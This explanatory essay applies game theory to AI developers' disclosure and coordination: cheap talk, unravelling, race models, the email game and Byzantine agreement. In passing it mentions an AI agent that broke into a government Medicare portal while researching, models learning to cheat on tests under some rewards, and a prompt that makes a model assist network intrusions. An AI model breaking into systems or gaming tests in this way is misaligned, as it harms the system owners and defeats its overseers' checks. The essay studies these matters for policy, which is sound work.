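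The further apart the two sides' wishes are, the fewer intervals they can use. In this example, a gap of 1 point allows up to seven intervals, a gap of 5 allows three and a gap of 10 allows two. At 25 points or more, nothing Firm A says carries any information. The intervals also get wider towards the top, so good news is vaguer than bad news. For instance, "below 30" covers 30 points and "above 30" covers 70. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture on cheap talk notes that parties with identical interests can be completely honest, while directly opposed interests leave only "babbling", which the receiver may as well ignore.

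Anthropic's public statement that AI had sped up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2", gives a range rather than an exact figure. That does not show that the company was shading the truth, since honest people round numbers too. But a regulator that wants more detail from a developer has to bring their interests closer together or find a way to check the developer's claims, because it will get little by just asking for a more precise figure.

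### When silence counts as bad news

Now suppose Firm A can prove its score, perhaps because an outside evaluator has signed the result. It can still say nothing, but it can't lie. It also wants the regulator's estimate to be as high as possible.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) studies this problem using a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them, for instance because of truth-in-advertising laws. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to the economist Sanford Grossman, who published his own version in 1981.

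If the regulator knows that many developers have all tested their models but none publishes a score, its best estimate for each is the average, 50. Every developer with a score above 50 would then gain by publishing. The developers still silent would have scores between 0 and 50, with an average of 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too. The average among the silent drops to 12.5, and more developers publish. This unravelling stops only at 0, where a developer does equally well by publishing or staying silent.

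In this account, the seller is under pressure to publish even though no law requires it, because the buyer treats whatever the seller leaves out as unfavourable. Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism".

Milgrom acknowledges that this assumes a lot. The buyer must be able to verify both the product information and a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable ones. Suppose Firm A runs 20 tests on a model, the scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the system card has room for only five. The best five will average about 86, although all 20 average about 50. A reader who knows that Firm A ran 20 tests can allow for the selection, but one who thinks it ran only five will badly overrate the model.

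### When there may have been no test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would move the share price without affecting the business. In his model, some managers have no information and cannot prove this, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 developers have tested their models and 300 have not, and that the untested models are no better or worse than the rest. The 300 have nothing to report, but their models would average 50 if tested. A developer that knows its score will also stay silent if that score is lower than the regulator's estimate for the silent group.

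Developers stop joining the silent group at a score of about 35. Roughly 248 developers have tested and scored below that, with an average of nearly 18. With the 300 untested models included, the silent group averages about 35, so a developer with exactly that score does equally well by publishing or staying silent. The other 452 developers who tested publish their scores. The regulator's estimate for the silent group is right on average, but it can't tell which of the 548 silent developers are hiding a score.

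To find this cut-off in general, let *p* be the share of developers that have not tested. The cut-off *T* has to equal the average score of the silent group, which Kevin Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, writes as a weighted average of the two kinds of silent firm. For scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, that condition is

*T* = [50*p* + (1 − *p*)*T*²/200] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*T*/100],

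and its solution is *T* = 100√*p* / (1 + √*p*).

| Share of developers that have tested | Tested developers that stay silent |
|---|---|
| 100% | None, except perhaps at 0 |
| 99% | Those scoring below 9 |
| 90% | Those scoring below 24 |
| 70% | Those scoring below 35 |
| 50% | Those scoring below 41 |

Because of the square root, a little doubt about whether a developer has tested lets a surprising number of bad results stay hidden. Even if 99% of developers have tested, the 9% of them with the worst results can withhold those results, and they are the developers a regulator most needs to find.

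OpenAI said nothing about its breach of the Medicare portal for weeks, apparently because it did not know about it, and then said nothing for about another four weeks after it knew. Nobody in Canberra could have told from the outside whether the company was unaware of the breach or was withholding what it knew.

### Duties to test, register and publish

If a law makes every developer test, and the regulator can confirm that each one has, *p* falls to zero and staying silent once again fails to hide bad results. In theory, the law doesn't also need to require developers to publish. It does need good enforcement, as the 99% row of the table shows.

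A duty to publish test results can discourage testing if there is no duty to test. Under voluntary disclosure with 70% of developers tested, the regulator gives an untested developer an estimate of 35. If that developer tests in secret, it can publish a good score and withhold a bad one, which raises its average estimate to about 56. It therefore has a strong incentive to test, though partly because it can hide a bad result. If developers had to publish every result, the regulator would know that a silent developer had not tested and would give it an estimate of 50. Testing would also bring an estimate of 50 on average, so even a small cost would make it unattractive, most of all to a developer that already suspected a problem.

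Developers may also disobey a duty to disclose. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that firms weigh what they would gain and lose by complying, even when they face penalties. Suppose everyone else complies, so the regulator estimates a silent developer's score at 50. A developer with a score of 20 then gains 30 points by hiding it. If there is a 10% chance that the truth comes out, the penalty must be as bad as losing 300 points to offset that gain. Compliance by others increases the temptation to hide a bad score because it makes silence look more innocent. A regulator can also make honesty less damaging to the developer, for instance by promising lighter treatment to those who come forward.

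Advance registration means telling the regulator about a test before running it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Once Firm A has registered a test, it can no longer pretend that there is no result, so silence about that test suggests the result was bad. Readers can also use the register to see whether the five results in a system card came from five tests or 20. If Firm A has to register the number of attempts and the scoring rule, it can't choose them afterwards.

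A developer could get around a register by running a test privately first and registering it only after a good result. Regulators could give no credit for good results from unregistered tests, but that would not stop a developer from rehearsing a test privately, then registering and repeating it. Detecting this would require access to the developer's computing logs or staff. Registration would also have to allow improvised testing, since evaluators often find the worst problems by following up on something odd.

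### Where AI developers don't fit

Silence is informative only if the reader expects a message. If a frontier developer launched a model without reporting any hacking tests, people would immediately be suspicious, because everyone assumes that large developers run them. Readers don't have this expectation for new kinds of risk. In June 2026, for example, few people would have thought to ask whether an agent researching medical spending had broken into a government server.

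Outsiders can also only partly verify the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the extremes of a continuum, and a system card falls somewhere between them. A made-up figure could cause a scandal if discovered, but outsiders usually can't repeat the test. Weak elicitation can make a model look safer than it is without anyone lying.

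Publishing can itself harm a firm. It could give away a trade secret, like the "roadmap" that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish feared giving to rivals. Smith describes a model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia in which disclosure has a fixed cost. If that cost equals 10 points for Firm A, the firm will stay silent with any score below 20, even though everyone knows that it has tested. (At a score of 20, publishing leaves it with 10, which is also the average for scores between 0 and 20.) Smith thinks such costs are the likelier explanation for silence when managers clearly have the information. This explanation probably fits most standard tests at large AI companies, while Dye's model suits newer risks and smaller developers.

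Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on which results are good. A high score on a hacking test alarms a regulator, but it may impress investors and security firms. If a firm says nothing about its model's hacking skill, it could be hiding a dangerous model from the government or a weak one from its customers.

However, real managers disclose more bad news than these models predict. Smith suggests they may want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for keeping quiet. Anthropic and OpenAI both volunteered embarrassing facts about their agents in 2026. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face is weaker evidence of candour because the victim had already announced the attack and was likely to keep looking for the culprit.

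### Knowing how close a rival is

More information can usually help a regulator make a better decision, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argue in *Racing to the Precipice* (technical report 2013, journal article 2016) that it may lead rivals in a race to make worse ones. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.9, its AI has a 90% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

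A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two firms have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, and Firm A's capability is 1.8. If each firm knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability, so Firm A chooses 0.9. It can be this careful because it will probably win anyway. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level no higher than its lead. If Firm B's capability is 1.5, Firm A leads by 0.3 and cuts its safety level to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If Firm B's capability is 0.5, Firm A's lead is large enough for it to be completely safe.

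Making capabilities public therefore reduces the risk of disaster when rivals are unequal and raises it when they are closely matched. Across all possible pairs of capabilities in this example, the risk is 42% when capabilities are public and 33% when they are private. It is zero if the firms do not know even their own capabilities, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would benefit it. When rivals are less hostile, the risk can be lower with public information than with private. If enmity and the maximum capability are both 0.5, the risk is 67% with public information and 78% with private.

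Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model of two states, a parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness, governs how much a lead is worth. If one state's net performance is 0.1 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−0.1*m*)),

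where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. That comes to 52% if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 20. In a simulation with high enmity, public information was riskier than private information only when *m* was above about 6. In less decisive races, openness was safer, because it discouraged weak competitors from gambling and close competitors had less to gain from cutting corners.

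Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness early in a technology's development and high decisiveness near the end. If they are right, the same disclosure could be helpful at first and dangerous later. They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Credible Soviet figures might have prevented the build-up that Khrushchev's boasting helped to cause. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, revealed a close race and made the United States hurry.

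These cases illustrate the model but are weak tests of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and nobody knows its value for AI in 2026. Both models also leave out agreements to slow down. Firm A and Firm B can pause together only if each has some idea of what the other's AI can do, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of the trust such agreements need. The race models give a good reason to be careful about announcing a narrow lead to a hostile rival, but a poor one for hiding capabilities from a regulator, which is not in the race.

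### Sharing hazards and safeguards

The results about public information in races apply only to information about capability, such as "our next model can do things yours can't." They do not cover information about hazards, such as "rewarding models in this way teaches them to cheat on tests," or about safeguards, such as "this monitor catches most of the cheating."

In both race models, everyone already knows how dangerous it is to skip precautions, whereas real developers are still finding out. If Firm B learns that a shortcut is riskier than it had thought, it has a selfish reason not to take it, because winning the race is worth nothing if the winning AI causes a disaster.

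Sharing a safeguard can let teams take precautions without slowing down as much. Armstrong and colleagues do not work through this case, but their formulas cover it, because halving the amount by which safety slows a team has the same effect as doubling the maximum capability. In the example with an enmity of 1, a shared safeguard that halved this slowdown would cut the risk from 42% to 23% if capabilities were public, and from 33% to 8% if they were private. The benefit would be smaller if the safeguard also made the models more useful, as many do, since the firms might then race harder for a bigger prize.

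Many messages combine these kinds of information. If Firm A warns Firm B that its model can break into well-defended networks, Firm B learns about a danger, but also that the capability is within reach. Firm A could limit the damage by telling Firm B which tests to run and which precautions worked, and giving its scores and release plans only to the regulator. Competition law is another reason to keep release plans out of messages to a rival. Technical knowledge can even be traded for concessions. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

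### Warnings that help attackers

Armstrong and colleagues describe their finding as an information hazard, Bostrom's term for a harm that can come from spreading true information. A simpler example is a warning detailed enough to serve as instructions. Suppose Firm A discovers a prompt that makes its model help with network intrusions, and suspects that it works on Firm B's model too. Firm B needs the exact wording to reproduce and fix the problem, but an attacker could use the same wording immediately.

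Security researchers often deal with this by first telling those who can fix a flaw, then publishing later. Say Firm B needs a month to fix it, and there is a 5% chance that attackers will discover the wording on their own in that time. If a private warning doesn't leak, the risk stays at 5%, while immediate publication gives every attacker a month to use the wording before the fix. If attackers already have the wording, secrecy protects users much less and keeps them from taking their own precautions.

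Delaying disclosure until a flaw is fixed works less well when nobody can complete the fix. If a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't patch copies people have already downloaded. Details of the flaw might then stay dangerous for as long as anyone uses those copies.

When some developers withhold results because publishing them would be hazardous, others can do so merely to avoid embarrassment. Smith points out that Dye's model also applies when the silent manager has information but cannot credibly convey it. Suppose that every developer has tested, but 30% of them, whatever their scores, have sound security reasons not to publish. The arithmetic is the same as before, so developers that score below 35 and have no such reason can stay silent and be mistaken for those that do. In practice, developers with dangerous details to protect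 probably tend to have low scores, so a regulator should judge this kind of silence more harshly than the example suggests.

Firm A can give up most of that cover by publishing its score and saying that it is withholding the method. Attackers would still learn from a low score which model to try first, but they would have to find the wording themselves.

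## What parties can know when messages may be lost

Suppose Firm A has decided to tell Firm B everything about its dangerous model, and Firm B will believe whatever it reads. They may still fail to pause together, because each has to be confident that the other will pause, and emails can get lost. Firm B can confirm that it received the warning, but computer scientists have known since the 1970s that confirmations can't remove all the doubt, and economists later found that they can even make it worse.

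### The coordinated attack problem

The computer scientist Jim Gray posed the problem in 1978 as a story about two divisions of an army, camped on hilltops above a valley where the enemy is waiting. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have made no plan, and they can communicate only through a messenger, who might get lost or captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too.

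General A sends the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A can't yet attack, and General B realises this. B sends the messenger back with a confirmation, which also arrives. B doesn't know whether the confirmation got through, and if it didn't, A is still waiting. So A has to confirm the confirmation, and then A doesn't know whether B received that message. Even if every message arrives, the general who sent the last one doesn't know that it did.

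Halpern and Moses (1990) proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that no number of trips is enough. If no message arrives, B has heard nothing, so a joint attack is impossible. Now assume that no plan works with *k* delivered messages but some plan works with *k* + 1. The sender of the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Under a plan that works, nobody ever attacks alone, so the receiver must attack even if that message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary and *k* messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption. Since zero messages are not enough, no larger number is enough either.

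Halpern and Moses also explain the failure in terms of common knowledge, which requires endless levels of knowing what the other side knows. Each delivered message adds at most one level. A general who attacks under a plan that guarantees a joint attack can work out that the other is attacking, that the other can work out the same thing, and so on without end, so a guaranteed joint attack is always common knowledge. But if messages can always fail, exchanging them can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so if no messages arrived. Since the generals do nothing when no messages arrive, the only plan that never leaves one of them attacking alone is one in which neither ever attacks.

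### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a guarantee. Halpern and Moses showed that the generals cannot have even a looser guarantee under which each general who attacks can be certain that the other will attack eventually. However, they note that when the messenger usually gets through, the generals can easily make it very probable that if one attacks, the other will too.

Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, found the best plan for a version in which only the first general knows whether the enemy is unprepared. If messengers are reliable enough, the first general should attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, without waiting for confirmation, and the second should attack after receiving one message.

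Firms A and B could adopt the same plan. If 1% of emails get lost, then when Firm A's test finds the danger, both firms pause 99% of the time and Firm A pauses alone 1% of the time. Lost emails would lower the firms' average payoffs only slightly. With the payoffs from the earlier example, Firm A would average 1.94 and Firm B 1.99, compared with 2 each if no emails got lost.

This plan suits generals who obey orders, but Firm A can change its mind. If it sends its warning and hears nothing back, it may no longer want to pause, and Firm B may foresee this.

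### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) analysed what happens when both sides follow their own interests. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sets out the payoffs. When conditions are right for the risky action, each player gains *M* if both take it, a player who takes it alone loses *L*, and a player who plays safe gets nothing. *L* is larger than *M*.

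For the two firms, pausing is the risky action. If the other firm pauses, pausing is better than continuing by 1 (2 instead of 1). If the other firm continues, pausing is worse by 4 (−4 instead of 0). So *M* is 1 and *L* is 4. We assume that pausing also loses a firm *L* if there is no danger.

Say Firm A's test finds the danger in 10% of cases. When it does, A's computer automatically emails B's, and the two computers automatically confirm every message they receive until one is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, so on average 99 get through. Each firm then sees how many messages its own computer sent and decides whether to pause.

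If Firm B has received no email, it continues, because A's test most likely found nothing. The chance that A found the danger and the email got lost is about 0.1%.

Next, take Firm A when it has found the danger and sent one email but has no confirmation. Its email may have got lost, which had a probability of 0.01. Or the email may have arrived and the confirmation got lost, which had a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Firm A therefore puts 0.01 / 0.0199, or 50.25%, on its own email having been lost, in which case B will continue. Even if B is certain to pause in the other case, pausing is worth at most

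0.4975*M* − 0.5025*L*

to Firm A. This is negative whenever *L* is more than 0.99*M*. With *M* = 1 and *L* = 4 it is about −1.5, so Firm A continues.

If Firm B has received one email and confirmed it but heard nothing more, it sees a 50.25% chance that its confirmation was lost. Firm A would then have no confirmation and would not pause, so B continues too. The same calculation applies however many messages a firm has sent, so neither firm ever pauses.

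A more reliable channel does not help. If only one email in a million gets lost, about a million messages get through on average, but a firm that receives no reply still thinks the chance that its own last message was lost is slightly more than 50%. If emails could never get lost, the danger would be common knowledge and a joint pause would be an equilibrium again. Rubinstein's example shows that "almost common knowledge" can lead to completely different behaviour from common knowledge.

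### One message and no replies

The confirmations cause the problem because when Firm A expects a reply and gets none, its confidence that B has the warning falls from 99% to 49.75%. If the firms had agreed that B would not reply, A would learn nothing from silence and its confidence would stay at 99%. Pausing would then be worth 0.99*M* − 0.01*L* to A, which is positive as long as *L* is less than 99*M*. If Firm B received the email, it would know that A had found the danger and had good reason to pause.

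A single confirmation does little harm if both firms know it will be the last message. Firm B pauses after sending it, because the firm is 99% sure the message will arrive, and Firm A pauses if it receives the message. Rubinstein's game has no fixed last message, so however long the exchange has been, one player is still waiting for a reply.

A third party, such as a regulator, could instead announce the danger to both firms at once. Say each firm receives the announcement independently with a probability of 0.99, and both have agreed to pause on receipt. A firm that receives it is 99% sure that the other has received it too, so again pausing pays while *L* is less than 99*M*. With *M* = 1 and *L* = 4, the arrangements compare as follows when the danger is real:

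| What the firms have agreed | Confidence of the less certain firm | Both pause | One pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One email, no reply | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| One email and one confirmation | 99% | 98% | 1% |
| One announcement to both | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Confirmations until one gets lost | 49.75% | Never | Never |

The announcement does slightly worse than a single email because it has to reach two firms instead of one. But it can come from someone both firms trust. The table also probably overstates the risk that one firm pauses alone, because some failures, such as the regulator's website going down, would make both firms miss the announcement.

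*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) also adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way. They can then take the risky joint action if messages fail rarely enough. The limit depends on the payoffs, and for the two firms it is 20%, since each needs to be at least 80% sure that the other will act.

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) provides terms that precisely describe the difference between the announcement and the chain of confirmations. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone involved believes with probability at least *p* that it has happened. A fact is common *p*-belief if a *p*-evident event has occurred and, whenever that event occurs, everyone believes the fact with probability at least *p*. Whenever both firms have received the announcement, each is 99% sure that both have,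 so their joint receipt is 0.99-evident and therefore common 0.99-belief.

*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015), a set of lecture slides on that paper, shows why this matters for action. If each player needs confidence *p* before taking the risky action, a rule for when to take it is an equilibrium only if the event that triggers it is *p*-evident. The firms need a *p* of 0.8. In the electronic mail game, any rule such as "pause after sending 10 messages" has a borderline, and one of the firms, when it has just reached that borderline, is only 49.75% sure that the other has reached it too. A hundred confirmations give the firms many levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge but do not solve this problem.

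If a 1% chance of loss is still too high, Firm A should send the warning again instead of asking for a confirmation. If losses are independent, all three of three copies will be lost only one time in a million. But a spam filter that blocks the first copy will probably block the others, so Firm A should send them by different routes.

### How people and language models play

Real managers may not reason through 50 rounds of confirmations. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, tested this kind of reasoning in 802 people, using a game with uncertain arrival times instead of lost messages. Two colleagues arrive at work 10 minutes apart, between 8.10 and 9.10, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to meet in the canteen for coffee, but anyone who arrives at 9.00 or later must go straight to the office. If one goes to the canteen and the other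 to the office, both receive a large penalty.

Going to the canteen is risky for someone who arrives at 8.50, because their colleague may arrive at 9.00. It is also risky for someone who arrives at 8.40, because their colleague may arrive at 8.50 and go to the office to be safe. The same reasoning applies to each earlier arrival time, back to 8.10. The only completely safe strategy is for both to go to the office every time.

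Hardly anyone played like that. People who arrived at 8.40 chose the canteen about 90% of the time, and those who arrived at 8.50 chose it about half the time. When both players arrived before 8.50, they met in the canteen more than 80% of the time, but when one of them arrived at 8.50, almost half of the pairs went to different places. If both players in an online pair had always chosen the office with full confidence, each would have kept $9.80 of a $10 bonus. On average, players kept $2.36. People did not learn to play safe from the penalties, and when Bolander and colleagues asked afterwards which arrival time would make the canteen safe, fewer than 4% correctly answered that none would.

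If the boards of Firms A and B behaved like these players, they would probably pause together after a confirmation or two, whereas perfect reasoners would not. But they would be overconfident near the borderline, where one board thinks enough messages have got through and the other doesn't. The experiment may underestimate how well firms would do, because the players could not agree on a strategy beforehand and the 122 students among them played with no money at stake.

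Copies of the same language model seem to be good at one part of the problem, which is matching each other's choices. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports on around 53,000 games between such copies. They tended to do well when they needed to make the same choice, including in the stag hunt. That game has the same structure as the joint pause, because both players gain by taking a risk together and a player who takes it alone loses. The copies did worse when they needed to make different choices, because identical reasoning led them to the same one. If Firms A and B each asked their own model whether to pause, they would lose much of this advantage unless the models reasoned alike. The study also did not measure how copies cope with missing messages.

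### Announcements, rules and deadlines

A public announcement can help even if both firms already know what it says. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle in which two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your head," which both already know. He then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that they are muddy. Both say no the first time. Each then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other child would have seen no mud and said yes, so both say yes the second time. If the father had told each child privately, neither would ever have worked it out.

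People seem to respond to this difference. Bolander and colleagues cite several experiments in which people chose differently after public announcements than after private messages.

However, an announcement has to reach everyone together. Morris (2000) found in *Faulty Communication* that coordination can still fail when more than two players meet publicly in groups but never all at once. A regulator may therefore achieve less by briefing developers in small groups than by briefing them all in the same room. Publishing can also help attackers, as the last section explained, but the announcement need not include technical detail. "The condition in clause 4 has been met" is enough if the firms have already agreed what clause 4 means.

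The firms need such an agreement anyway, because even when both have heard the announcement, it is still an equilibrium for both to ignore it and continue. Suppose Firm A is 99% sure that B has received the announcement. To be 80% sure that B will pause, A must also be about 81% sure that B will keep to the agreement. Perfect delivery would only lower that figure to 80%, so at this point the firms would do better to make the agreement harder to break than to improve the channel. A contract with penalties or a regulator's order would help, although competition law may limit what the firms can promise each other.

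The agreement should also offer few options. Morris and Shin consider a game in which players choose from a continuous range and want to match each other, and the best choice for everyone depends on circumstances. Even if those circumstances are common *p*-belief with *p* very close to 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to make the same choice whatever the circumstances. This suggests the firms should agree on one or two fixed pauses rather than one whose length varies with how serious the finding looks.

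Another approach is to reduce *L*, the loss from pausing alone. A firm needs to be more than *L* / (*L* + *M*) sure that the other will pause, which is 80% in the example. Shortening the pause may not help, because if half the pause brings half the benefit and half the loss, the firms still need to be 80% sure. The agreement has to reduce *L* by a larger proportion than *M*. Suppose Firm A loses 4 from a lone pause because it lasts 40 days, and the loss builds up evenly. If A may resume after two days unless B has visibly joined in, *L* falls to 0.2 and the confidence A needs falls to about 17%. A would then pause in the electronic mail game even without a confirmation. However, A must be able to see whether B has paused, or it will abandon joint pauses too.

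Deadlines help when messages are certain to arrive but may be slow. Suppose an undated email always takes either one or two days. Two days after sending it, Firm A knows that Firm B has read it. But B may have read it only that day, in which case B can't rule out that A sent it the day before and is not yet sure it has arrived. Each further level of knowledge takes another day, so the firms never reach common knowledge in the usual sense.

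Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, argue that the problem is the usual definition of common knowledge, which requires everyone to gain the knowledge at the same instant. Under their definition, it is enough that when A sends the message, she knows that B will know its content when he receives it, and so on. They apply it to two generals who want to attack at sundown and need an hour to prepare. Around noon the first general learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive but may take between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, but the first can start preparing when the emissary leaves and the second when the emissary arrives, and both will be ready in time.

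To use this, the firms need to know the longest possible delay. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sat in an inbox for about 35 hours before anyone at Services Australia saw it, so a warning set to take effect after 24 hours would have done so unread. If the notice says that the pause begins at noon on Friday in a stated time zone, both firms can stop at the same moment instead of whenever each reads the message. But a later deadline keeps a dangerous model in service for longer, and no deadline can make up for messages that never arrive. Gonczarowski and Moses point out that the electronic mail game is a different problem, because its players don't have common knowledge even in a practical sense. In their analysis, common *p*-belief can take the place of common knowledge if delivery is very likely but not certain and mistakes do limited harm.

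### When silence triggers the pause

The firms can also treat silence as a warning. Each sends the other an "all is well" message every day, and each pauses if the day's message doesn't come. If Firm A finds the danger, it pauses and stops sending. Firm B then hears nothing and pauses within a day, so A doesn't need to send a warning that could get lost.

Halpern and Moses describe a protocol of this kind for two machines with synchronised clocks. Both send "OK" at the start, and at each tick they send another only if every "OK" due so far has arrived. If one gets lost, the machine that didn't receive it stops sending, and by the next tick the other machine also has evidence of a failure. So even a false alarm leaves one firm pausing alone for only about a day.

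This does not contradict the proof about the generals, who by assumption do nothing if no messages arrive. Here both firms pause if no messages arrive, so they can be sure of pausing together, give or take a day. They can no longer guarantee that they will both continue, since any lost message may stop them.

The scheme also makes bad results harder to hide. Under voluntary disclosure, a developer with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never ran the test. If silence triggers a pause, the developer has to send a false "all is well" message every day to keep operating. Sending false messages is a more serious offence than staying silent, and it leaves a record, but a developer willing to lie can still defeat the scheme.

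The main drawback is false alarms. Two firms that each send one message a day send 730 a year between them, so a 1% loss rate causes about seven false alarms a year. If a real danger appears once every two years, only about one pause in 16 will be real, and staff will soon look for ways to ignore them. The firms could instead wait until two messages in a row are missing before pausing. If losses are independent, this cuts false alarms to about one every 14 years, and nearly nine pauses in ten will be real, but the second firm will respond to a real danger a day later.

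The same numbers determine how much a firm can lose per false alarm before the scheme becomes worse than never pausing. A joint pause in response to a real danger is worth 2 to each firm, so one every two years is worth about 1 a year. With seven false alarms a year, the limit is therefore about 0.14 per false alarm. If the firms wait for two missing messages before pausing, the limit rises to 14.

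An attacker could also make both firms pause just by blocking their messages. A firm that has fallen behind could stop sending to hold up its rival, although it would have to pause too. To discourage this, the firms could agree that whoever stops sending must explain why to a regulator within two days. However, a firm that has just seen an alarming test result may need longer to find out whether the result is real.

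## Reaching agreement when some participants send false messages

The two generals in the last section trusted each other, and only their messenger could fail. Real participants may also send false messages. For example, an attacker might take over an evaluator's email account and send each firm a different verdict. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything at all, including different messages to different people. Such a participant needn't be malicious, because a broken computer can behave the same way.

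### One liar among three

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), asked when honest participants can still agree. In their story, a commanding general sends an order to several lieutenants, and the commander or any of the lieutenants may be a traitor. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent.

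Suppose an evaluator takes the commander's place and tells Firm A and Firm B whether to pause. Every message arrives, and each firm knows who sent it. The evaluator tells Firm A to pause, but Firm B reports that the evaluator told it to continue. Either the evaluator or Firm B is lying, and Firm A can't tell which. If Firm B is lying, the evaluator is honest and Firm A has to pause. If the evaluator is lying, Firm A sees the same messages, so it will pause in that case too.

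Firm B faces the same problem in reverse. If the evaluator tells it to continue, it has to continue regardless of what Firm A says. So when the evaluator lies, A pauses alone, which is the outcome A most wants to avoid. Further discussion doesn't help if the liar keeps telling the same lies.

Adding a fourth participant solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator also writes to Firm C, each firm tells the other two what it heard, and each then follows the majority of its three reports. If the evaluator honestly tells every firm to pause and Firm C lies about it, Firms A and B still have two true reports each, so both pause. If the evaluator is the liar, all three firms are honest, so they end up with the same three reports and make the same choice.

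When messages are unsigned, coping with *f* liars takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants. Lamport and colleagues prove this by reducing larger groups to the case of three. If six participants could cope with two liars, three could cope with one by each playing two of the six parts, but three participants can't cope with one liar. Seven participants are enough to cope with two. The same bound applies if participants only have to act at roughly the same time, such as within 10 minutes of one another. The number of messages also grows quickly, from nine for four participants to 156 for seven using the paper's method.

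### What signatures change

A digital signature is a piece of data that only the signer can produce but anyone can check. Firm A can show Firm B the evaluator's signed order to pause, and B can show A the signed order to continue. Both then know that the evaluator contradicted itself and can follow a rule they agreed on beforehand, such as pausing whenever this happens. Firm B also can't invent an order that the evaluator never signed. Lamport and colleagues showed that, with signatures, the honest participants can agree however many liars there are.

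They still need time to compare what they have received. Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, proved that reaching agreement despite *f* liars takes *f* + 1 rounds of messages, even with signatures. Suppose the evaluator and Firm C are lying. In round one, the evaluator sends everyone a signed order to continue, and secretly gives Firm C a signed order to pause. In round two, Firm C shows the secret order to Firm A but not to Firm B. If the exchange ended there, Firm A would know about both orders, but Firm B would know about only one. Firm A needs a third round to pass the secret order on to Firm B.

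In round *k*, Dolev and Strong's protocol accepts an order only if it carries *k* different signatures. An order that first reaches Firm A in round *f* + 1 therefore carries *f* + 1 signatures. Since at most *f* participants are faulty, at least one of those signatures belongs to an honest participant, who has already sent the order to everyone else. Participants pass on at most two different orders, because two are enough to show that the sender is faulty. With at least *f* + 2 participants, no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than *f* + 1 rounds, even if the faulty participants only fail to pass messages on.

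Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, notes that the protocol also requires participants to work through the rounds in step and to share a system for checking signatures. A signature proves only who signed a message. A verifiable signature on OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach could have let Services Australia rule out an ordinary hoaxer, but its staff would still have had to find out whether the vulnerability was real.

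### When there is no deadline

Working in rounds requires a time limit, so that participants know when to stop waiting. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that if there is no limit on how long messages can take, and even one participant may stop without warning, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the others will ever decide. This holds even if nobody lies and every message eventually arrives.

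Participants cannot tell whether another participant has stopped or is just slow. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead, it may still be running and have decided differently. The proof shows that there is always some starting position from which both decisions are possible, and that an unlucky order of message deliveries can keep both possible indefinitely.

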